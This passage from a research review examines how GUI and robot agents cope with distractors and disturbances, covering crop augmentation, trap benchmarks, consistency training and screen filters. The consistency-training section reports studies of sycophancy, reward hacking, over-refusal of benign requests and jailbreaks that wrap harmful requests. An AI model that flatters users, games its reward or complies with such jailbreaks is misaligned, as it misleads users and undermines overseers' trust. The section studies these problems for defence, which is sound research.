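The task therefore requires equivariance, and SVEA's condition for a safe alteration holds only if the click moves with the crop.

VISTA makes eight crops of a screenshot, has the model click once in each, and treats the eight clicks as one GRPO group. In ordinary GRPO, all eight attempts use the same screenshot and are nearly identical, so they usually all hit or all miss and give no training signal. Fewer than 5% of ordinary groups contained both hits and misses, compared with about 20% of groups with crops.

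The crops also made training less stable, since the model sometimes stopped producing valid coordinates. VISTA therefore adds the correct answer for one view as a ninth example, called an anchor. The anchor doesn't count towards the group's mean. It gets the same weight as a successful click, but only if at least one of the model's own clicks succeeded. A group of eight misses has a standard deviation of zero, so without this rule, dividing by almost zero would give the anchor an enormous weight. Accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro fell from 64.3% to 57.8% when Qiu and colleagues added an anchor without the rule.

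### How much the crops contribute

VISTA's largest reported gains are over models without this training, and ordinary GRPO achieves most of the same improvement. On ScreenSpot-Pro, VISTA raised Qwen3-VL's score from 55.5% to 63.4% at 4 billion parameters, from 52.7% to 65.8% at 8 billion, and from 53.7% to 67.0% at 30 billion. Ordinary GRPO reached 61.5%, 63.4% and 65.9%, so VISTA added 1.1 to 2.4 points. On the newer Qwen3.5 models, it beat ordinary GRPO by 0.9 to 2.0 points.

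The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL shows where the improvement comes from:

| Training | ScreenSpot-Pro accuracy |
|---|---|
| Supervised | 59.8% |
| Supervised, with augmentation | 60.5% |
| GRPO | 63.4% |
| GRPO, with augmentation but ordinary groups | 64.0% |
| GRPO, with groups across crops | 64.3% |
| GRPO, with the anchor only | 64.8% |
| VISTA (groups across crops and the anchor) | 65.8% |

Grouping the crops together raises the score only 0.3 points above ordinary augmentation. ScreenSpot-Pro has about 1,600 tasks, and if two equally good models disagreed on 10% of them, their scores would typically differ by about 0.8 points by chance. The small differences in this table could therefore be noise. The complete method's advantage over GRPO is more credible because it appeared in all six comparisons on this benchmark.

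Qiu and colleagues also measured stability by testing each example on the full screenshot and eight random crops. Worst-view accuracy counts an example as correct only if the model succeeds in every view.

| Model | Full screenshot | Average over crops | Worst view | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.8% | 81.3% | 71.5% | 17.3% |
| GRPO | 94.2% | 93.0% | 87.6% | 8.3% |
| VISTA | 95.7% | 96.3% | 92.4% | 5.8% |

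Ordinary GRPO accounts for about three quarters of the total fall in the flip rate, though it never trained on crops. VISTA's further improvement is substantial, especially in the worst view. But these are training examples, and the test crops come from the same procedure as the training crops, so the results may not hold on new pages or with other alterations. (Qiu and colleagues give the sample as 250 examples, but the percentages fit 396 examples and can't all come from 250.)

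Another experiment seems to support the idea that moving the answer matters. Qiu and colleagues replaced the crops with resized copies of the full screenshot, which leave the correct answer unchanged on the 0 to 1,000 scale. Accuracy fell from 60.3% to 52.0% during training, while ordinary GRPO ended at 61.5%. They suggest that the model didn't have to learn how its answer should change with the view. This could explain why resizing didn't help, but not why it lowered accuracy, because the answer doesn't move in ordinary GRPO either.

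### Who decides what the crop may remove?

VISTA needs a labelled target for every training example, and the label determines what a crop may remove. In the shop example, the second crop starts 108 pixels from the top, so it cuts away the newsletter's Sign up button at (1100, 90). This is allowed when the instruction is "buy the laptop". If the instruction were "sign up for the newsletter", the program would reject the crop because the button would be the target and the crop must contain it.

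The person or program that labelled the target therefore determines what counts as relevant to the instruction. The model learns to find the target in different views, but the training procedure never has to determine which content is irrelevant. Crops remove content near the edges and change the position of what remains, but they add no distractors, so success with crops is only indirect evidence that a model can ignore a banner.

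The label can also be too narrow, because it marks only the element to click, while an instruction may also refer to a neighbouring element. If a crop kept the button but removed the word "Email", the instruction "click the button above Email" would no longer make sense. VISTA's large crops and margins reduce this risk but don't eliminate it.

### Why the two studies may disagree

Wang and colleagues found no benefit from training on altered pages, while Qiu and colleagues found a modest one. An obvious difference between the studies is the training objective. GRPO rewards any click inside the target. In VISTA's comparison, it scored 3.6 points higher than supervised training before either used augmentation.

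But the objective can't be the whole explanation, because supervised training also worked for Qiu and colleagues, and augmentation added another 0.7 points. They started from a general model with more to learn about interfaces, whereas UI-TARS-1.5-7B had already trained on about 50 billion tokens of interface data. They also used about 120,000 examples, froze the vision modules and apparently trained the rest of the model, which allows far more change than a rank-8 correction.

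The alterations differ as well. A crop keeps the page's appearance and moves the answer by an exactly known amount. Restyling and zooming redraw the page, sometimes into something no real website would show, and a small correction may fit those oddities rather than make the model ignore them. Finally, VISTA's stability test used the same kind of crop as its training, while Wang and colleagues also tested zoom and relational instructions. The two results are compatible if training on crops teaches a model to handle crops and little else. Testing VISTA's models on Wang and colleagues' pages would help settle this.

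### Rewarding agreement

VISTA compares clicks across views, but it rewards each click separately. *Consistency as Inductive Bias* (Zou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) adds a reward for consistency. Its method, ConsistRoll, trains models to answer questions, many of them mathematical, about images. It puts attempts on an original image and a rotated copy into one GRPO group and pairs them up. A correct attempt earns 1, and each attempt in a pair earns a bonus λ if both are correct and agree.

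If the model is right with probability p₀ on the original and p₁ on the copy, the expected reward per attempt is

½ (p₀ + p₁) + λ p₀ p₁

Suppose one model is right 60% of the time on both the original image and the copy, while another is right 100% of the time on the original but 20% on the copy. Both have an average accuracy of 60%, but the product p₀p₁ is 0.36 for the first and 0.20 for the second, so the bonus favours the more stable model. The answers must be correct because a model could otherwise earn the bonus by giving the same wrong answer every time.

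ConsistRoll raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average on nine mathematical and logical measures from 50.3 to 52.8. Ordinary GRPO raised it to 50.6, and supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 41.5. ConsistRoll's gain over GRPO combines the effects of the bonus and the rotated images. On screens, a similar reward would have to check whether two clicks hit the same element, since the correct coordinates may differ.

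Without labels, rewarding agreement is riskier because it can reinforce a distractor that the model usually follows. *Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for GUI Grounding via Region Consistency* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2025) has a model predict the target's box 16 times on the same screenshot, and rewards each prediction for overlapping with the others. This improves a model that is usually right, and raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B from 80.1% to 85.1% on ScreenSpot-v2 after training on that benchmark's screenshots without their labels. But if ten predictions are identical boxes around the banner's button and six are identical boxes around the correct Buy button, the banner predictions each get a reward of 1 and the correct ones 0.6, so training makes the wrong answer more likely.

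### The same response with and without irrelevant text

Consistency training for language models uses the model's own behaviour on a clean prompt as the training target. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) applies it to sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user's wrong opinion, and to jailbreaks, which wrap a harmful request in text that gets the model to comply. For sycophancy, the clean prompt might be an arithmetic question, and the wrapped prompt might add "I like answer A, but what do you think?"

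They compare two methods. In bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which James Chua and colleagues introduced, the model answers the clean prompt, and fine-tuning then teaches it to give the same answer to the wrapped one. Activation consistency training (ACT) works on the internal representation h instead. It minimises

‖ h(wrapped) − h(clean) ‖²

averaged over the model's layers and over the words that end both prompts. The clean representation comes from the original model and stays fixed.

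Both methods reduced sycophancy about equally well, without lowering accuracy on ordinary questions. BCT was much better at preventing jailbreaks. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it cut the success rate of attacks on one benchmark from 67.8% to 2.9%. But it also made the model refuse more requests that looked harmful but weren't. On average across two tests of such requests, the model answered 75.5% after BCT and 88.3% after ACT. However, 38.1% of attacks still succeeded after ACT, compared with 5.7% after BCT. Irpan and colleagues warn that a model trained to ignore irrelevant text may learn to ignore too much.

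The two methods also differ in whether they target an invariant action or an invariant representation. In a sycophancy experiment with Gemma 3 4B, BCT made the model's answers to the two prompts more alike while its internal representations of them moved further apart. A model can therefore learn to disregard a cue in its response while still representing it internally, which is how a GUI agent should treat a banner.

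BCT also seems easier than ACT to adapt to screens. A developer could record the model's click on a clean page, add a banner, and train the model to click the same element in its new position. ACT would be harder to apply if the banner pushed the page down, because the same part of the image would then show something else. With either method, whoever chooses the clean and altered versions has to know that the banner is irrelevant to the instruction.

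The clean response also has to be right. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied BCT and ACT to models they had trained to misbehave. Both methods greatly reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. But sycophancy rose by an average of 10.0 percentage points with BCT and 18.8 with ACT, although only the ACT increase was statistically clear. These models were often sycophantic even on clean prompts, so training on their own answers made them more consistently sycophantic. Irpan and colleagues started with models that usually answered clean prompts well, which probably explains the different result.

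Africa and Mani's test of spurious correlations is closer to the distractor problem. They trained models to rate restaurant reviews partly by an irrelevant cue, such as whether the review mentioned the ambience. BCT reduced reliance on such cues by 13.2 points on average and ACT increased it by 9.5, but neither effect was consistent across 20 runs. If a GUI model has learned a similar shortcut, such as clicking the brightest button, it may use it on the clean page too. A developer would then have to check the model's clicks on clean pages before training on them, which requires some of the labels that consistency training was meant to avoid.

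## Does practice in disturbed interfaces teach agents to cope with new disturbances?

An altered screenshot tests a single click, which has no further effect. In a live interface, a pop-up over the Buy button stays until the agent closes it, and a careless click on it may open another app. The agent earns a reward only if it finishes the purchase.

Nobody then has to label the correct click on each screen. If a few attempts in a GRPO group close the pop-up and buy the laptop, while the rest keep clicking where the button used to be, training makes closing the pop-up more likely.

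The designer still has to choose disturbances that leave the task achievable. The reward also misses anything that doesn't affect the outcome it checks. If a pop-up has "Allow" and "Deny" buttons for camera access, either button closes it and can lead to a reward of 1, so practice could teach the agent to accept any pop-up's request. The disturbances must also vary enough. If every training pop-up has its Close button in the top right corner, the agent may just learn to click that corner. Invariant causal prediction has the same difficulty when its environments are too similar.

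### Ignoring a disturbance and handling it

An agent can ignore a newsletter banner at the top of a shop page because the best next action is still to click Buy, so its action should be invariant to the banner. A pop-up that covers the button changes the best next action, because the agent has to close the pop-up before returning to the purchase. An incoming call on a phone also changes the best next action.

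A higher success rate under disturbance may therefore mean that the agent learned to ignore irrelevant content, that it learned a routine such as closing every dialog, or that it became better at using the interface in general. The difference matters because an agent that closes every dialog would fail if the user wanted the newsletter and the sign-up form was a dialog.

Researchers could use different controls to distinguish these explanations. Giving an agent the same amount of training without disturbances would measure the gain in general skill. Tests in which the instruction requires using a dialog would show whether the agent closes every dialog. To test for invariance, researchers could add content that needs no response and check whether the agent still clicks the same element.

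### Ten traps, one at a time

Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?*, include the most useful of these controls, training without disturbances. Their benchmark, AnTrap, has 236 phone tasks, and a program springs one trap during each attempt. The tasks remain achievable: people completed 94.1% without traps and 93.4% with them. There are ten kinds of trap in four categories:

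- **State traps** show a pop-up, or blur or cover part of the screen.
- **Thinking traps** mislead the agent for one step, by showing it an old screenshot or changing labels, for example from "Save" to "Delete".
- **Action traps** alter what the agent does. They shift its tap by 20 to 50 pixels in each direction, change the type of action (such as a tap into a long press), or redirect the action, for example to a different button.
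- **Round traps** disrupt the course of the task. They freeze the phone for a while, switch to the home screen or the list of recent apps, or press Back.

Only the pop-ups are clearly distractors. Most of the other traps hide or falsify information, or interfere with the agent's actions.

Gan and colleagues trained two models, GUI-Owl-7B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B, with GRPO on 600 tasks that didn't overlap with the test tasks. Each model had one run without traps and ten runs with one kind of trap each. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts. In each row, "trap" means the model trained with that row's trap.

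| Trap in the test | GUI-Owl: untrained | GUI-Owl: ordinary practice | GUI-Owl: trap practice | UI-TARS: untrained | UI-TARS: ordinary practice | UI-TARS: trap practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.1 | 69.9 | 69.5 (mean of ten runs) | 29.7 | 36.0 | 35.6 (mean of ten runs) |
| Pop-up | 43.2 | 45.3 | 54.2 | 28.0 | 29.2 | 36.4 |
| Obscured screen | 57.6 | 58.9 | 66.5 | 27.1 | 28.4 | 35.2 |
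| Old screenshot | 40.7 | 41.9 | 45.8 | 21.6 | 22.5 | 25.8 |
| Changed labels | 58.9 | 59.7 | 64.0 | 22.9 | 23.7 | 27.1 |
| Shifted tap | 59.3 | 62.7 | 67.4 | 17.8 | 20.8 | 25.4 |
| Wrong type of action | 55.5 | 58.5 | 64.0 | 21.2 | 24.2 | 28.8 |
| Redirected action | 57.2 | 55.5 | 60.6 | 21.2 | 21.6 | 26.7 |
| Frozen phone | 42.4 | 42.8 | 44.9 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 26.3 |
| Switched screen | 26.3 | 27.5 | 29.2 | 13.6 | 14.4 | 15.7 |
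| Forced Back | 35.6 | 36.0 | 36.4 | 20.8 | 21.2 | 21.6 |

On ordinary tasks, practice with traps raised success by 6.4 points for GUI-Owl and 5.9 for UI-TARS. Practice without traps raised it by 6.8 and 6.3 points, so these gains reflect general skill and were not due to the traps.

Ordinary practice helped little once a trap appeared. With pop-ups, it added only 2.1 and 1.2 points, while practice with pop-ups added 11.0 and 8.4. If rerunning an agent changes about 13% of outcomes, as in the study of web agents, chance typically moves a score over 236 tasks by about 2.3 points. Practice with pop-ups beat ordinary practice by 8.9 and 7.2 points, so its advantage is probably real. For thinking and action traps, the advantage was between 3.3 and 5.5 points in all ten comparisons. For round traps, it was at most 2.1 points, which chance could explain.

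The pop-up result probably reflects a learned routine, at least in part. The pop-ups include permission requests, dialogs, full-screen advertisements and notification banners. An agent can often ignore a banner, but it has to close a full-screen advertisement. Separate results for these two types would help distinguish invariance from a routine. The standard pop-ups come from a bank of 92 templates, so testing on new templates would show how much of the gain comes from familiarity.

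### Why some traps resisted practice

Gan and colleagues conclude that practice with traps isn't enough for agents to overcome the multi-step ones, because the agents rely too much on the current screen and too little on what happened before. This is plausible, since after a jump to the home screen, only the history shows that the agent had already chosen a laptop and was about to pay.

Having too few successful attempts to learn from doesn't explain the difference. Before training, UI-TARS solved 28.0% of tasks with pop-ups and GUI-Owl solved 35.6% of tasks with forced Back, yet UI-TARS improved by 8.4 points and GUI-Owl by only 0.8.

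But results on the same benchmark suggest that other kinds of training can help agents overcome these traps. A newer model of similar size, GUI-Owl-1.5-8B-Think, solved 66.1% of ordinary tasks. Without any practice on AnTrap, it solved 65.3% with forced Back, 63.1% with a frozen phone and 57.2% after a switched screen. GUI-Owl-7B did almost as well on ordinary tasks but solved only 26.3% after a switched screen. The older models or the short training run may therefore explain the failure, and Gan and colleagues' conclusion seems too strong.

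### Practice with every trap at once

Gan and colleagues tested each specialised model only on the trap it was trained on, so they have no direct evidence on whether practice with one trap helps with another. They could get some by testing the pop-up model on the other nine traps, which would require no further training.

Gan and colleagues also trained one version of each model on all ten traps, chosen at random. With pop-ups, GUI-Owl then solved 46.2% of tasks and UI-TARS 30.1%. This was about one percentage point more than after ordinary practice and far less than after practice with pop-ups alone. The other traps showed a similar pattern. Each trap made up only about a tenth of the practice, and they suggest that this spread the training signal too thinly. But if practice with one trap had helped much with the others, the mixture should have done better. This matters in practice because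 a deployed agent has to cope with every kind of disturbance using one model.

The way GRPO compares attempts may contribute, because when attempts at the same task meet different traps, one can score above its group simply because its trap was easier. Sun and colleagues deliberately mixed disturbances within groups of four attempts, and their agent still became much better at coping with pop-ups. But a second model also contributed to that result, and the test used the same kinds of disturbance as the training.

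### Disturbances held back for the test

A fairer test of generalisation uses disturbances that the agent has never seen. In *ENVS*, Zhou, Zhong and colleagues (2026) provide one for desktops, called OSWorld-Noisy. They wrote 153 small programs that generate disturbances. Of these, 45 imitate another person working in a different application, 99 produce interruptions such as notifications and update dialogs, and 9 interfere with the agent's window, for example by partly covering it. Training may use 129 of the programs, and the other 24 appear only in the test. Each test task has one disturbance, which is the same for every model.

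The study also introduces a training method, ENVS, which searches for successful attempts before any training takes place:

1. At each step, the model proposes several actions, and the program groups those that are nearly the same.
2. The program follows the most common proposal and tries the main alternatives on other virtual computers.
3. A script checks each final state, and the program discards failed attempts.
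4. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model the steps of the successful attempts, with more weight on tasks that it rarely solved.

Zhou and colleagues compared ENVS with ARPO, a version of GRPO that reuses earlier successes. They trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B with each method, once with disturbances and once without, and tested every version in both conditions. This design separates the effect of the disturbances from that of the search. The scores are the percentages of 300 tasks solved in at least one of eight attempts:

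| Training | Clean test | Test with new disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7 | 20.3 |
| ARPO, clean | 26.7 | 23.7 |
| ARPO, disturbed | 22.3 | 21.7 |
| ENVS, clean | 30.3 | 28.3 |
| ENVS, disturbed | 29.0 | 29.0 |

In the disturbed test, ENVS beats the untrained model by 8.7 points with disturbances in training and by 8.0 points without them. The difference of 0.7 points is two tasks out of 300. With ARPO, practice with disturbances led to six fewer solved tasks. Chance would typically change the result by about six tasks, so there is no good evidence that practice with the 129 programs helped with the 24 new ones.

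The test also left little room for improvement, since the new disturbances lowered the untrained model's score by only 2.4 points. Counting a task as solved after one success in eight attempts hides the harm from disturbances even more than Pass@3 does.

Most of the successes came on the 86 of 300 tasks that the agents had practised. The version of ENVS trained with disturbances solved 88.4% of these in the disturbed test, compared with 5.1% of the other 214. This comparison exaggerates the role of familiarity, because Zhou and colleagues chose the 86 tasks for practice on the basis that the untrained model sometimes succeeded on them. Even so, the test mainly measures how well agents cope with new disturbances during familiar tasks.

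The agent's score of 29.0% in both conditions doesn't establish invariance, because gains on some tasks could cancel out losses on others. The flip rate, which is the share of tasks whose outcome changes between conditions, would show whether this happened. Zhou and colleagues list the appropriate response to each kind of disturbance, such as ignoring it, waiting, closing it or returning to the right window. Success rates for each response would show whether the agent had learned to ignore disturbances or to handle them.

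Practice with disturbances appeared to help on a different test, which measures whether the model refuses impossible requests to locate something on a screen. The untrained model scored 14.8%. ENVS without disturbances lowered this to 1.9%, while ENVS with them raised it to 16.7%. Attempts that included waiting and recovering may have kept the model from learning that it must always click.

### Learning to try again

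Transfer is clearer in agents that call software tools through text. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on requests with typing errors, duplicate tools and misleading tool descriptions. They then tested it on a disturbance absent from training, in which the first tool call returned an error, such as a timeout, and the model had to respond.

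There were 1,194 such tests. A model trained in the same way on clean examples failed 808 of them, and the model trained on altered examples failed 702. Failures in which the model gave up without another tool call fell from 380 to about 240, while failures with a wrong call rose from 428 to about 462. The model had learned to keep trying after an error, which suits many kinds of error. It hadn't learned to ignore errors, and it shouldn't, because they require a response.

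Some of this transfer comes from avoiding the harm done by training on clean examples. Before either kind of training, the model failed about 750 of the tests, fewer than after clean training. Practice with altered examples prevented about 50 failures compared with this starting point, half as many as when compared with clean training.

The same study includes the kind of transfer test that AnTrap lacks. When tool descriptions were misleading, the model trained on clean examples was right 18.8% of the time. Accuracy rose to 23.0% with training on the other kinds of alteration, and to 30.3% when an equally large training set included misleading descriptions. Training on the other alterations thus produced a little over a third of the gain achieved when misleading descriptions were included.

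It isn't clear what share of training examples should contain disturbances. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026), which also trains tool-using agents, found that the benefit levelled off at about 30%, and suggested that a larger share would weaken what agents learn from clean examples. In *AgentRobustBench*, however, altering all the examples worked as well as altering half of them, and performance on clean tasks was almost the same.

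*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tests the opposite combination in robots, familiar disturbances during new tasks. It fine-tunes a robot policy on eight tasks, with ten demonstrations each, and evaluates it on others. The policy's robustness score on new tasks was 96.3% when something blocked the arm's path and 91.7% when the robot's own state had changed, but only 20.8% when the camera's calibration had changed. Changing the calibration alters the relation between what the robot sees and how it has to move. Changing a screen's resolution similarly alters the relation between what a GUI agent sees and where it has to click, and Sun and colleagues' training helped least with that disturbance.

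### Objects that a robot can ignore

Most of these disturbances require a response. By contrast, those in *World-Gymnast* (Sharma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) are objects that a robot can usually leave alone. The robot arm follows written instructions such as "put blue cup on plate", so a pink cup that is a distractor under one instruction may be the target under another.

The policy trains inside a world model that generates video of what its actions would do. GPT-4o scores each video, giving a reward of 1 if the task is completed and 0 otherwise, and GRPO updates the policy. In one version, an image editor adds irrelevant objects to the starting images of 10% of the training episodes. The editor receives the instruction and must keep the task achievable, so what counts as irrelevant is again decided before training.

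Sharma and colleagues report these success rates on the original tasks, without added objects:

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Supervised only | 58 ± 4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 74 ± 3% |
| With added objects | 78 ± 2% |
| With new instructions | 81 ± 1% |
| With five extra tasks | 81 ± 4% |

Adding objects improved the result by 4 points. If the margins are standard errors, the standard error of that difference is about 3.6 points, so the improvement could easily be chance. New instructions and extra tasks helped at least as much, which suggests that any gain comes from more varied practice and not specifically from distractors.

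Sharma and colleagues show examples from new scenes with added objects but give no success rates. In one example, the supervised policy picks up the wrong cup, while both reinforcement learning policies pick up the right one, including one that never practised with added objects. The examples therefore support reinforcement learning more than they support practice with added objects.

A better test would run both policies on the same new scenes, with and without the extra objects. If practice with distractors makes a policy more invariant, adding the objects should change its movements less and reduce its success rate less. The test should also change the instruction so that an added object becomes the target, since a policy that had only learned to avoid unfamiliar objects would fail.

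## Can the instruction be used to filter the screen before the agent acts?

A developer can place a filter between the screen and the agent instead of training the agent with disturbances. A filter that uses the instruction can remove the newsletter banner when the task is to buy something and keep it when the task is to subscribe, which an encoder that never sees the instruction can't do. But the filter has to predict what the agent will need before the agent has done anything.

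### Asking a language model what matters

*Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* developed this approach for robots, in three steps:

1. **Describe the scene.** A segmentation model and a captioning model turn the camera image into a list of objects and their locations.
2. **Select what matters.** GPT-4 receives the instruction and answers yes or no for each type of object and each colour.
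3. **Rebuild the image.** The program sets the pixels of relevant objects to one and all other pixels to zero.

A policy then learns from demonstrations to act on the rebuilt image alone. It never receives the instruction, because the image already marks what the instruction refers to. For "buy the laptop", a similar filter would list the shop page's elements, keep the price, the delivery date and the Buy button, and blank out the banner. Listing the elements should be easier on a web page than in a kitchen, since the accessibility tree already contains them.

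The main experiments used a simulated robot arm, 29 types of object and 81 colours and textures. With 10 to 50 demonstrations, policies using the filter consistently succeeded more often than policies that learned from the whole image and the instruction. They also did better when test scenes had new colours or an extra object. GPT-4's selections worked about as well as those of 18 human participants, who needed much more time. However, the simulator supplied a perfect list of objects. On a real four-legged robot, most failures came from the captioning model, which couldn't describe some objects that the segmentation model had found.

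The filter can also delete something the user cares about but didn't mention. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks a robot to throw away a can and prefers that the robot keep away from electronics. The instruction doesn't mention laptops, so the filter removes them from the scene.

Their remedy compares pairs of demonstrations. If the user moves differently in two scenes that look identical after filtering, the filter has probably removed something that matters. A language model then proposes preferences that could explain the difference, such as "avoid electronics", and gives each a probability. If one stands out, the system adopts it; otherwise, it asks the user. This works only after a preference has changed a demonstration, and a shopper's wish not to order the same laptop twice may never do so.

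### Cleaning the image without the instruction

Control agents can often manage with a filter that doesn't use the instruction. *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* (Fang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces one called ACO-MoE for images damaged by rain, snow, haze, blur, noise, low light or heavy compression. It sends each frame to one of several repair networks. In simulation, the chosen network restores the image and predicts a mask of the robot and the objects in its task, and the program replaces everything outside the mask with a constant colour.

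Claude Opus 5.5 wrote short descriptions of the foreground for each task, such as "orange stick figure" for the running walker. A segmentation model used these descriptions to label the training images with masks. The descriptions stay the same for the whole task.

In eight control tasks where the type of damage changed every five steps on average, DreamerV3's mean return fell from 769 to 562. ACO-MoE raised it to 730, recovering 81% of the loss. With video backgrounds, training without the mask lowered the return by 57%, while training without image repair lowered it by 11%. The mask therefore seems to provide most of the benefit against videos. Its contribution may be smaller than it looks, because the controller had trained on masked images and was unfamiliar with whole scenes.

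Fang and colleagues also tested ACO-MoE on a real robot arm, using two tasks. Under motion blur, the arm succeeded in 3 of 40 attempts without ACO-MoE and 35 of 40 with it. In a dim room with added noise, its successes rose from 0 to 33 out of 40. This version of ACO-MoE returned the whole repaired image because the arm's policy had trained on whole scenes. The gains therefore come from repairing the image, not from removing irrelevant content.

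Repair could carry over to screens, since a blurred screenshot needs sharpening under any instruction, but Wu and colleagues found that blurring barely reduced GUI agents' performance. The mask has no equivalent on a screen, because no part of a shop page is the foreground under every instruction the way the walker's body is in every walking episode.

### Searching a large screenshot in parts

In *UI-AGILE*, Lian, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model could gain from seeing less of the screen. They cropped the ScreenSpot-Pro screenshots to 1024 by 1024 pixels, keeping the target in every crop. The accuracy of one grounding model, UGround-V1-7B, rose from 31.6% to 56.0%.

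In real use, nobody knows in advance which crop contains the target. Their method therefore searches the whole screenshot in parts:

1. The program cuts the screenshot into four overlapping parts, each with 60% of the original width and height.
2. The grounding model clicks once in each part.
3. The program cuts out a small picture around each click.
4. A vision-language model judges whether each picture matches the instruction, and the click with the strongest "Yes" wins.

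The instruction thus filters possible clicks instead of pixels, whereas MVP chooses among its views by a vote. Filtering clicks improved every model that Lian and colleagues tested. Their own 7-billion-parameter model rose from 44.0% to 48.7%, and OS-Atlas-7B from 18.9% to 33.1%.

UGround-V1-7B reached 36.6%, so it gained only about a fifth as much as when the crop was known to be right. Most of the four parts don't contain the target, but the model still clicks something in each, so it has more chances to click a distractor. With Lian and colleagues' own model, at least one of the four clicks was right for 59.2% of the targets, so choosing the wrong click lowered accuracy by 10.5 points. A small picture of a button may also not show enough to judge whether it matches an instruction such as "click the button above Email".

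The method's main benefit is accuracy, and it saves less computation than Lian and colleagues estimate. The computation for attention grows with the square of the number of image tokens, n. Their estimate assumes four parts with n/4 tokens each, which gives 4 × (n/4)² = n²/4, a quarter of the original. But each part covers 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the screenshot, so the total is closer to 4 × (0.36n)² = 0.52n². The four parts also contain 44% more tokens in total than the full screenshot, which increases the rest of the computation.

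### Dropping image tokens

Visual token pruning discards some of a screenshot's image tokens, mainly to save computation. According to *Where and How to Prune* (2026), reducing the number of tokens before the image encoder lowers performance, so pruning should happen later, in the language model.

Wang, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, compared ways of choosing which tokens to keep. With GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, they obtained these accuracies:

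| Image tokens kept | ScreenSpot-v2 | ScreenSpot-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| All | 93.8% | 70.3% |
| 10%, at random | 33.8% | 6.1% |
| 10%, evenly spread | 43.8% | 10.7% |
| 10%, by relevance to the instruction and variety (CDPruner) | 33.2% | 11.3% |
| 10%, by TRACE | 73.9% | 37.6% |

On ScreenSpot-v2, CDPruner's use of the instruction to choose which tokens to keep was no better than chance. Wang and colleagues argue that choosing tokens by relevance keeps those from a few strong matches and leaves other areas of the screen with none. For "buy the laptop", a picture of the laptop might match the words better than the Buy button does.

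TRACE relies less on the instruction. It first detects elements such as buttons and text fields and gives their patches extra weight regardless of the instruction. It then adds tokens one at a time, favoring tokens that are relevant to the instruction and different from those already chosen. Finally, it reserves part of the token budget for tokens spread across the screen. TRACE still loses 20 points on ScreenSpot-v2 and nearly half the accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro. None of the pruning methods in the comparison beat the full screenshot on any of the six benchmarks.

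Pruning causes a further problem over several steps. An agent can save time by storing and reusing the tokens of earlier screenshots, but any token it discards when a screenshot arrives is then missing from every later step unless the system encodes the screenshot again. Wang and colleagues found that when a screen reappeared under the same goal, tokens chosen using the instruction missed the new target, while tokens chosen using the layout still covered it.

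Suppose the instruction is "buy the cheaper of these two laptops". The first laptop's price may not seem useful while the agent is opening the second laptop's page, but the agent needs it one step later to compare the two. On Mind2Web, a benchmark of steps in web tasks, Wang and colleagues kept half the tokens from the current screenshot and a tenth of those from earlier ones. The agent got 52.9% of steps right with all tokens, 45.5% with tokens selected by TRACE, 35.1% with tokens selected at random, and 27.9% with tokens selected by CDPruner.

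### Trimming the page's text

Other filters work on text. *FocusAgent* (Kerboua, Omidi Shayegan et al., 2025) numbers the lines of the accessibility tree and gives them, with the user's goal, to a small language model. The model is instructed to keep a line when in doubt, and it returns the ranges of lines to keep. The agent then receives the shortened tree, with a note wherever lines are missing.

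They tested this filter on WorkArena L1, which has 330 office tasks, and on 381 tasks from WebArena, which uses copies of common kinds of website. The filter removed between 50% and 63% of the text.

| Agent's model | Filter's model | WorkArena L1 | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No filter | 53.6% | 36.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1-mini | 51.5% | 32.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-5-mini | 53.2% | 39.6% |
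| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No filter | 56.7% | 44.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.1-mini | 52.7% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | No filter | 27.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | GPT-5-mini | 38.2% | 21.8% |

Each figure has a standard error of 2 to 3 points, so only Qwen3-235B's gain on WorkArena is clearly larger than chance. For GPT-4.1 on WorkArena, the filter based on GPT-4.1-mini cut the cost by 19%. But each step took 10.1 seconds instead of 2.5, because the filter has to read the whole page before the agent can start.

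*Prune4Web* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by having the filter's model generate keywords without reading the page's code. A planner model uses the screenshot to write a sub-task, such as "find the destination field". The filter's model turns the sub-task into weighted keywords, and an ordinary program scores every element by how well its text and attributes match them. A final model chooses among the 20 highest-scoring elements.

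Given correct sub-tasks, a fine-tuned model with 3 billion parameters found the right element in 88.3% of cases with the filter, compared with 46.8% when it had to read the full page. The gain is real, but the model was small and handled long pages badly. On live websites, the filter made no difference to GPT-4o, which completed 42.1% of tasks either way, and raised GPT-4o-mini from 26.3% to 31.6%. Zhang and colleagues report 30 live tasks, but these percentages can't come from 30 tasks. They fit 19, which would make GPT-4o-mini's gain a single task.

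Stronger models may do better without trimming. *Read More, Think More* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026) compared the accessibility tree with the page's full HTML, which was about eight times as long. On WorkArena L1, GPT-5.1 scored 55.8% with the tree and 73.3% with the HTML, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 52.4% to 67.0%. The much smaller gpt-oss-20b fell from 46.4% to 27.6% with the HTML, and it more often tried to use elements that didn't exist.

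The HTML in these tests included the order in which elements overlap, which may explain why the stronger models made fewer clicks on elements covering the target. The accessibility tree leaves this information out, although an agent facing a pop-up needs it. If newer models keep getting better at handling long pages, the main remaining reason to trim them will be cost.

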